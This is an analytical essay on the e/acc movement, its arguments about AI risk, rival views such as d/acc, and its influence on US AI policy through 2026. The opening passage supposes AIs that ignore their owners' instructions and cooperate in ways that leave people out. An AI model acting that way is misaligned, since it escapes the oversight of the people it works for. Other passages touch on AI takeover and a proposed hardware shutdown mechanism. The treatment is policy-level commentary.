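Competition may stop one AI from dominating the others, but it does not make any of them controllable. AIs that ignore their owners' instructions could check one another, or they could cooperate in ways that leave people out. Competition can also weaken human control, because a company that has people check each decision is slower and may lose to one that lets its AI act alone. That would add to the process Dan Hendrycks warned of, in which selection favours AIs over people.

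Critics of e/acc recognize that a single dominant AI would have its own dangers. In *Pick Your Poison*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Mowshowitz weighed the risks of one powerful AI against those of many and discussed the need to pace frontier AI development.

Verdon is calmer because, as he told Manifold, today's AI systems have little or no interest in their own survival. They start up, read some notes like the amnesiac in the film *Memento*, do a bit of work and shut down. He accepted that people could build them differently, and said that threats to bomb data centres might then provoke a war between humans and machines. But in the same interview he said that AIs were gaining persistence, and that he wanted everyone to own a personal AI that keeps learning. If that happens, his reason for staying calm will no longer apply.

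### Who would hold the power

When asked for his nightmare, Verdon described a world government that takes over the leading laboratories and convinces people that they can't be trusted with AI. It then uses its own AI to "engineer consent for anything", and democracy becomes an illusion. In support, Hsu argued that an AI ban would have to cover the whole planet, because leaving out Singapore, for example, would let Singapore win, and that whoever enforced the ban could control everyone else.

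This is e/acc's best argument, and many people who work on AI safety share the fear behind it. In 2025, Tom Davidson and two colleagues published a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power. But an unregulated market can also concentrate power, since only a few companies can afford the data centres that train leading models. The same expense makes limits easier to enforce, because a regulator could watch a few dozen enormous sites and ignore what Verdon called "every person in a basement". If cheaper methods ever let people train dangerous models at home, enforcement would become far more intrusive and his warning would be far more serious.

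Verdon's own example was Anthropic's dispute with the Trump administration over its model Mythos. He said that the government used the model for warfare against the company's wishes, and that other customers then lost access to it. He argued that this would not have happened if OpenAI and xAI had had equally capable models. If his account is accurate, a company's having good intentions does little to control how others use what it builds.

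As a remedy, Verdon wants the First Amendment to cover "synthetic speech" and a new Second Amendment to protect private computing power, an idea he had already discussed in Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024). These protections would make it harder for a government to reserve AI for itself, but they would not narrow the gap between a citizen with one computer and a company with a million chips, which is the danger he puts first.

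### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen took his argument about regulatory capture from the economist Bruce Yandle. During Prohibition, Baptists supported the ban on alcohol out of conviction, while bootleggers profited because it removed their legal competitors. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if licences kept out start-ups and open-source developers. He predicted that the bootleggers would win, as he thinks they usually do, and that the result would be a cartel.

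He had some evidence. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI's Sam Altman had told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Fixed costs also fall hardest on small firms. A rule that costs $5 million a year to comply with would take 0.05% of a company's revenue if it earns $10 billion, and 50% if it earns $10 million.

But a rule that benefits a large company can still be a good rule, and a danger is no smaller because someone profits from warning about it. Not everyone who warned about AI was in business. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely, and Bengio ran a research institute in Montreal. Andreessen's own firm invests in AI start-ups, so he, like Verdon, has a financial interest in having no rules. Lawmakers can make rules less favourable to large companies by exempting small developers, although large companies may still influence the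 regulator. It makes more sense to ask who would pay for each proposed rule than to assume that every rule is a scheme to protect large companies.

### Open-weight models

E/acc supporters see open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, as the main way to spread power, because no company or government can cut off a user who already has a copy. Verdon told Manifold that open source is "not perfect" but does spread power. Outsiders can also examine open models for faults.

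The same property makes a mistake permanent. A company can suspend a customer or correct a model on its own servers, but it can't recall copies from strangers' computers. Those strangers can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

Findings from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre partly supported both sides in November 2026. CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The attacks were faster and cheaper than before but not new in kind, and the agency said good security practice would stop nearly all of those it had seen.

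So open models do help criminals, but closing them would not have been enough to prevent misuse, because criminals also bought access to closed models. The finding fits Verdon's view that better defences are the answer to misuse. It is less reassuring about biology, because a company can install a software fix overnight, but a new vaccine has to go through trials and then reach billions of people.

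### The race with China

Andreessen ended his 2023 essay by calling Chinese dominance in AI the greatest risk of all. He borrowed Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy, "We win, they lose." Verdon told Manifold that China would secretly break any agreement to pause, because AI has "too much upside". He also rejects comparisons with nuclear weapons, saying that they only destroy, while intelligence creates order and can repair the damage done by its misuse.

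A one-sided American pause would give China time to catch up, and governments don't always keep their promises. The Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in breach of its 1972 missile-defence treaty with the United States, but American satellites found it in 1983 and the Soviets eventually admitted the breach. Big data centres are also hard to hide, since they need huge amounts of power and large shipments of chips. Inspectors would have more trouble finding secret software improvements, so an agreement could limit cheating without ruling it out.

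The argument also depends on whoever builds the most powerful AI being able to control it. If neither country can, the United States gains little by building it six months before China. The argument is also hard to reconcile with e/acc's support for open weights, because anyone can download an open model, including people in China. Supporters can reply that openness helps America innovate faster, or that the world should run on American models. Either may be true, but they still have to accept that China will get some of the advantage.

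### Where Yann LeCun agrees

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning and Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, reached similar conclusions for different reasons. In June 2023 he argued against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark in a public debate in Toronto on whether AI poses an existential threat. According to a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, LeCun observed that past panics about technology had proved overblown, while Tegmark observed that weapons once killed dozens of people and can now kill millions. Neither observation establishes whether AI is more like the technologies whose dangers were exaggerated or more like weapons.

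Like e/acc, LeCun supports open models and opposes limits on research. He also accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying against open competitors. But he would regulate products that use AI, and he doesn't argue from thermodynamics. He thinks that language models understand too little of the physical world to become dangerously intelligent, and that engineers can build goals and guardrails into whatever replaces them. He therefore relies on good design to keep people in charge, whereas Verdon relies on markets. LeCun's view of language models is less reassuring now, because a model can break into a company's computers without understanding the physical world. His proposal for built-in goals and guardrails is still a plan, and it will have to work on systems that don't yet exist.

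### Verdon against Leahy

In 2023, Yudkowsky wondered what he and Verdon would debate, since they seemed to him to agree about what would happen and disagree only about whether it was good. A commenter under *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* relayed a friend's view that e/acc is mainly set apart by its belief in "alignment by default", the idea that markets will make AI behave well because killing people is bad for business. Verdon's later remarks fit the friend's view better, because he predicts how machines will behave.

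Connor Leahy debated him in February 2024. Leahy had co-founded EleutherAI, which released open language models, and then founded the AI safety company Conjecture. The Modern CTO Podcast now introduces Leahy as US Director of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

In Machine Learning Street Talk's three-hour *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024), Leahy pressed Verdon on whether there was anything he would not accelerate. They discussed whether to ban any technology at all, with leaded petrol as a test case, and whether people should be free to publish the designs of an F-16 fighter jet. Leahy also raised the question of whether e/acc would want the false vacuum to collapse, a hypothetical event that would release vast energy and destroy everything it reached. This is a fair question for someone who derives his values from physics.

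According to Mowshowitz in *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy* (2024), Verdon briefly admitted that he values other things besides growth and free energy for their own sake. If other things count too, people have to decide how much growth to give up for them, and they can't work that out from physics. Mowshowitz also complained that Verdon kept switching between modest claims and extreme ones.

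Verdon pressed Leahy on what he would do instead, and on how anyone could trust existing institutions with so much control. They reached Leahy's proposals only after an hour and forty minutes. Mowshowitz is on Leahy's side, but he called Verdon's questions excellent and said that many lack good answers. Leahy said that society must set limits on competition and that the state ultimately uses force to uphold them. Verdon later joined in accusing Leahy of calling for violence. Mowshowitz rightly dismissed the accusation, since the state ultimately upholds every law by force, including the property laws that markets depend on.

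By 2026 Verdon had softened a little. He told Manifold that he used to favour pure decentralization but now wants a balance. He argued that little information reaches the top of a large system, so only simple instructions should come back down. His model is the Federal Reserve, which he describes as making one choice for the whole economy. He could imagine some regulation of AI, but he thought that none of the current proposals had the right scope and that "no regulation is best" until people understand how the technology works. This case for waiting is less convincing because he is also trying to build the technology as fast as possible. His argument for simple instructions also implies that a single limit on the computing power used to train a model should be more acceptable than a long set of detailed rules.

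Verdon also said that he created the Beff Jezos character for his tweets because social media rewards extremes. The character would take the opposite extreme from the doomers and pull opinion, and then policy, in his direction. Critics who quote Jezos may be attacking something that Verdon only partly believes, but he meant the exaggeration to affect policy, so he has little reason to object when people take it seriously.

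### D/acc and its neighbours

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed an alternative called d/acc in his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". The "d" stands mainly for defence, but also for decentralization and democracy. Buterin agrees with e/acc that technology has done enormous good and that central control is dangerous, but he doesn't think every technology should be accelerated equally.

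He would speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. These include air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light, wastewater testing and faster vaccines against disease, as well as secure computer hardware and software mathematically proven to be free of certain faults. He also favours tools that help people judge information, such as the notes that users add to misleading posts on X, and local solar power, which would make towns harder to cut off. He argues that people can stay both safe and free when defence is easy, as in Switzerland's mountains, but turn to a strong ruler for protection when they are frightened of attack.

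D/acc addresses e/acc's fear of tyranny better than a world government would, but defensive technology is often hard to separate from offensive technology. A program that finds security holes helps whoever runs it first, whether they want to fix the holes or exploit them. AI is the hardest case because people can use the same model to design a vaccine or a virus.

In "d/acc: one year later", published in January 2025, Buterin proposed making people legally liable for harm done with AI. If that was not enough, he suggested a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI machines would contain a chip that needed weekly approval from three international bodies. To make the system hard to abuse, the approval would work for every machine or for none, so the people in charge could not exempt their allies. The proposal still comes close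 to the global control that Verdon fears. In July 2025 Buterin also criticised the scenario *AI 2027* for giving a hostile AI extraordinary powers while leaving its human targets with weak defences, though he still preferred slower progress.

Other labels are less developed. Supporters of bio/acc want to speed up biotechnology, partly so that people can keep pace with machines. H/acc usually means a human-centred version, whose supporters judge progress by what it does for people.

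Two larger movements share e/acc's impatience with stagnation. In 2019, Patrick Collison, who co-founded the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen called for "progress studies", a research programme on why some places and periods produce so much more progress than others. Its followers can count safety as a kind of progress. The abundance movement takes its name from a 2025 book by the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, who want America to build more homes, clean energy and public transport. Like e/acc, they would remove many rules that get in the way, but they also want a government capable of building things itself.

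## How far did the movement shape Silicon Valley and US policy?

People joined e/acc by adding the term to their Twitter profiles. Marc Andreessen did so in 2023, as did Garry Tan, the president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator. The movement had little formal organisation. Io Dodds reported in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future* that Malcolm Collins, who campaigns for higher birth rates, looked for allies there and found no conferences, meetings or foundations. Followers spread e/acc through memes. They copied the "/acc" ending for their own causes, used "decel" and "doomer" as one-word rebuttals, and could buy hoodies printed with an exponential curve.

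Supporters of e/acc also held parties. On 6 November 2023, a few hours after OpenAI's developer conference, hundreds of people packed a San Francisco nightclub for "Keep AI Open". Kevin Roose, in *The Automation Race*, described a banner reading "Accelerate or Die" and a diagram of a neural network with the motto "Come and Take It", which American gun owners also use. Verdon's company, Extropic, co-sponsored the party. Grimes played a set, though she said she deeply disagreed with the movement and wanted to encourage discussion in "enemy territory".

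People who used the label meant different things by it. Rohan Pandey, an AI engineer who organised a gathering of about 65 people, told Dodds that building AI follows from the "thermodynamic will of the universe". Another supporter, the investor Nick Davidov, cared about solving problems "here and now" and thought the wealth from progress would pay for repairing its harms. Sam Altman replied to one of Beff's tweets with "you cannot out-accelerate me". This shows he read Beff, but he probably had not adopted the movement's views, since he also asked the Senate to license the most capable models.

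The publicity also hurt the movement. Grimes warned the founders in March 2023 that their style made people at non-profits panic and "agitate for government regulation", according to The New Atlantis. By December, officials in Washington had heard of e/acc, mainly as a bad example. That month the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, told a defence conference that breaking things was too dangerous with AI, and she named "effective acceleration" as the attitude to avoid.

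### Andreessen's manifesto

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) brought e/acc's ideas to a much larger audience. Andreessen credited Nick Land with the term "techno-capital machine", called the market economy a form of intelligence, and wanted to put intelligence and energy in a feedback loop and "drive them both to infinity". Verdon and Bayeslord had connected capitalism, intelligence and energy in much the same way fifteen months earlier. Andreessen told readers to study both of them and included their account names in his list of "patron saints".

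Marc Andreessen left the physics out of his manifesto, including the thermodynamic god and the will of the universe. He also disagreed with the "Notes" about humanity's successors, writing that the techno-capital machine "works for us" and hoping for a population of 50 billion or more. He declared a belief in "accelerationism" but did not use the term "e/acc" in the manifesto.

The rest is mostly free-market economics, which he could have learned from others on his list, such as Adam Smith and Milton Friedman. He had also published "It's Time to Build", a similar call for more construction and invention, in 2020. E/acc seems to have given him a vocabulary and an enthusiastic audience for opinions he already held.

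Andreessen denied that techno-optimism was a political or utopian philosophy. Meyer (2023) disagreed in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Meyer is plainly right about the politics, since Andreessen named "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" as parts of a sixty-year campaign against technology and life. Not everyone who wanted to build more liked the manifesto. In *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin listed Ezra Klein, who later co-wrote *Abundance*, among its hostile reviewers.

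### The OpenAI board crisis

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, e/acc supporters immediately blamed effective altruists. Fortune China (2023) reported that Andreessen posted "E/acc!" the next day. Verdon wrote that no one would ever trust doomers again. Pirate Wires' *OpenAI, the Complete Story* called the director Helen Toner the "decel queen of darkness".

The OpenAI board said it dismissed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, had worked in the effective altruism movement. Their background gave some support to the story of accelerationism against altruism, but The Gazelle's *Microsoft Scores Temporary Coup at OpenAI* (2023) called that story misguided. A person familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds that existential risk had played little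 part, and that the directors mainly feared Altman was gathering power and escaping their oversight. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the affair for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down, and that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal.

Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 or so employees threatened to leave unless Altman returned. They were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at roughly $86 billion, and Microsoft had offered them jobs, so their threat was not necessarily a vote for acceleration, though supporters could read it that way. E/acc influenced how people on Twitter understood the crisis, but there is no good evidence that it affected the outcome.

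### Biden's order and SB 1047

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two weeks after the manifesto appeared. Among other things, it required companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the government and share the results of their safety tests. No model was then known to have used that many operations. E/acc supporters disliked the order but could not stop it.

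They had more success in California. State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state could have sued them if their negligence led to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. A start-up that spent $5 million training its own model or adapting someone else's was exempt. For start-ups, the cost of compliance was therefore a weaker objection than their fear that large developers would stop releasing open-weight models if they might be held responsible for what others did with them.

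Andreessen's firm and Tan's incubator campaigned against the bill, but so did Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nancy Pelosi, who did not need e/acc to persuade them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and might miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. That reasoning is close to the opposite of e/acc's view. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener that makes large developers publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. The veto was a victory for a broad lobby that included prominent e/acc supporters, but there is no evidence that they decided the outcome.

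Elon Musk fits neither side. He praised e/acc's memes but signed the letter calling for a six-month pause, then launched his own AI company, xAI, before the six months were over. In August 2024 he said that California should probably pass SB 1047.

### Trump and the tech right

Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024, citing cryptocurrency rules and a proposed tax on unrealised gains as well as AI. Trump repealed Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. He had promised to do so in December 2023, seven months before their endorsement, when he complained that AI would censor Americans, so it is hard to credit them with the repeal. Smith (2025) notes in *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* that Trump barely mentioned AI while campaigning. When he did, he said that America had to "take the lead over China" and be "very careful".

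The tech investors' influence is clearer after the election. David Sacks, an investor who co-hosts the podcast All-In, became Trump's AI czar. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that he helped build the policy around moving fast, removing regulations and treating China as a greater threat than catastrophe. Andreessen now sits on the president's science council, which Sacks co-chairs. Sriram Krishnan moved from Andreessen's firm to the White House as an AI adviser. Buterin thanked Krishnan for comments on his 2023 essay, so Krishnan had also read the case for d/acc.

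The administration presented its AI Action Plan in July 2025 at an event that All-In co-hosted, as Fortune (2025) reported. One of its three parts, "Accelerate AI Innovation", encourages open-weight models, which e/acc strongly supports. Neither the title nor the policy need have come from e/acc, since "accelerate" is an ordinary word and Meta had also been lobbying for open models. The plan also includes tests for national security risks, research into how AI systems work, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. It looks like the work of investors, security officials and technical advisers with different aims.

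State laws were harder to remove, and the tech right could not win over Congress even with the president's support. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state regulation of AI. Large technology companies had lobbied for the ban, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, because a president cannot repeal them himself. By May 2026, Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* judged such a ban even less likely to pass than before.

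### The case of Jim O'Neill

Jim O'Neill, who became deputy secretary of the US Department of Health and Human Services in June 2025, looks like the best example of e/acc reaching high office. In early 2024, Asparouhova named him among the people whose attention e/acc had caught. She wrote that some of these people put "e/acc" in their profiles, but did not say that he did.

His record suggests that he reached similar views on his own. He had worked in the same department under George W. Bush, and then for the investor Peter Thiel. In 2014, eight years before e/acc existed, he proposed that regulators approve drugs once companies had shown they were safe, and let patients find out whether they worked. As deputy secretary he encouraged the department's staff to use ChatGPT, but officials across the administration were promoting AI at the time. Although an e/acc sympathizer held office, his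 case is only weak evidence that the movement changed what the office did.

### Effective altruism as the enemy

The administration's own policy began to shift in 2026. In May, Anthropic's model Mythos alarmed the White House so much that officials considered checking powerful models before release. Sacks and industry leaders warned that a 90-day review would slow American laboratories while China raced ahead, and Trump weakened the plan. This is the clearest case of accelerationists changing a federal decision, because Basu reports who objected, what they argued and what happened next.

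In June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposed export controls on Anthropic that amounted to a licensing regime, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Andreessen had warned against licences for AI in 2023. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* argued that e/acc supporters were to blame for their own disappointment.

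Then in September, a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, caused a stir in Washington with warnings about AI safety. The hosts of the podcast All-In called the uproar an orchestrated "doomer" campaign. Three days later, Trump telephoned Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at the podcast's conference, and dismissed the idea of an AI takeover as a hoax. An X account linked to the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). On 16 September, the account posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist and the promise that America "will NEVER be an effective altruist country" (Mathur, 2026, *P(doom)*).

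E/acc's founders started by trolling effective altruists, and four years later a government department was doing the same. The officials may have picked this up from Sacks or Andreessen. But the department also had its own quarrel with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and had already accused the company of hiding behind effective altruism's rhetoric. Dario and Daniela Amodei, who run Anthropic, don't call themselves effective altruists.

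Sacks had been making a similar accusation since at least November 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported his claim that "propaganda money" from effective altruists had turned Americans against AI. His evidence was a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The poll shows a real gap but not its cause, since the two countries differ in far more than their exposure to effective altruism. The philosopher Peter Singer (2026) defended effective altruism in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, writing that donors had directed $1.4 billion to charities expected to save over 340,000 lives, or about $4,100 a life. That is a good answer to an attack on effective altruism as a whole, but it doesn't address AI.

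The investors kept their access to Trump. Sacks had left the White House by September but could still reach the president directly. When Trump announced a new AI czar position that month, the possible candidates included another All-In host, Chamath Palihapitiya, according to Basu. A White House spokesman, Kush Desai, replied that Trump listens to a variety of experts and that the president's open line to technology leaders had helped widen America's lead. Desai's reply confirms the access but doesn't show whose advice Trump took.

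The industry also put money into the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million, has Andreessen's firm as one of its main backers. It chose the New York assemblyman Alex Bores as its first target because of his AI safety bill. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reported that the attack boosted his campaign. Basu reports that Sacks gave his blessing to a midterm operation of similar size, meant to advance Trump's AI agenda and punish candidates who favoured tougher regulation. People inside the AI laboratories feared that voters would come to see any warning about catastrophe as an attack on Trump.

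### What became of the label

In September 2026, Basu described Trump's "accelerationist AI doctrine" and the investors behind it without using the term "e/acc". Mathur used the term but mistakenly called Andreessen a co-founder of the movement. By then, people associated acceleration with Andreessen and Trump, and had largely forgotten e/acc's pseudonymous founders and its arguments from physics.

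The movement seems to have been absorbed into government rather than to have clearly won or lost. Officials had come to share e/acc's enemies and some of its impatience, but nobody in government was using its claims about the will of the universe to justify export policy. Its supporters may also have had less use for a rebellious label once they were advising the president.

The AI race would probably have happened without e/acc. Dan Hendrycks told Dodds that competitive pressure drives the major events in AI, and that "other ideologies, don't really matter that much". OpenAI's history supports his view. Its founders set it up in 2015, seven years before the first e/acc post, partly because they feared Google's lead.

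### A veneer on old interests?

If money and rivalry explain so much, e/acc may do little more than justify what the industry already wanted. Molly White argues in Citation Needed that both e/acc and effective altruism put a thin layer of philosophy over the industry's usual impulses. She asks why these philosophies so reliably make their followers richer, and where to find the billionaires who adopted one and concluded that their fortunes were indefensible. She thinks Andreessen wants to return to a time when people revered founders and left them alone.

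Asparouhova gives a kinder account. She writes that e/acc appealed to many people outside AI who were tired of hearing that their work was shameful. Bayeslord insisted that the founders supported work on making AI safe, which he called "reliability engineering". White better explains why investors promoted the label, while Asparouhova better explains why engineers enjoyed it. Verdon doesn't fit White's account easily, because he left a comfortable job and moved in with his parents, though people who start companies often make such sacrifices in the hope of getting rich.

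Critics on the left ask what else the money could pay for. Mother Jones quotes Beff's view that charity is a waste and that people should invest in start-ups, and objects that problems such as maternal deaths and homelessness already have solutions that nobody will fund. Andreessen argues in the manifesto that innovation is itself philanthropic, citing an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators capture only about 2% of the value they create, which leaves roughly fifty times as much for everyone else. But an average over the whole economy does not show that a particular invention helps the poor, or that its harms are small. Nordhaus won his Nobel Prize for work on climate change and has long argued for taxing carbon.

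The academic critique is broader and less careful. Metcalf (2025), in *Trump 2.0 Runs on Tech Accelerationism*, argues that Silicon Valley and the far right share a strategy of breaking institutions quickly, and cites DOGE, the cost-cutting project that Musk led, as an example. He says the best explanation for cuts to biomedical research is a belief that AI will soon replace most scientists. Simpler explanations include the administration's fights with universities and a conservative wish to shrink the government that is decades older than e/acc. *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* is more cautious. It counts e/acc as one of several intellectual influences but doubts that officials such as Russell Vought, the White House budget director, read such manifestos.

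Metcalf is more persuasive when he tells readers to ask "accelerating toward what?" Émile Torres similarly told Dodds that the argument between e/acc and effective altruism is a "family dispute" that leaves out discrimination, the environment and other present harms. Some supporters do take such harms seriously. Davidov worried about clerical workers in Pakistan and Indonesia who would lose outsourced jobs to AI, and he expected growth to pay for fixing such problems. It may well, but those workers will get none of the money unless companies in California choose to share it or a government makes them.
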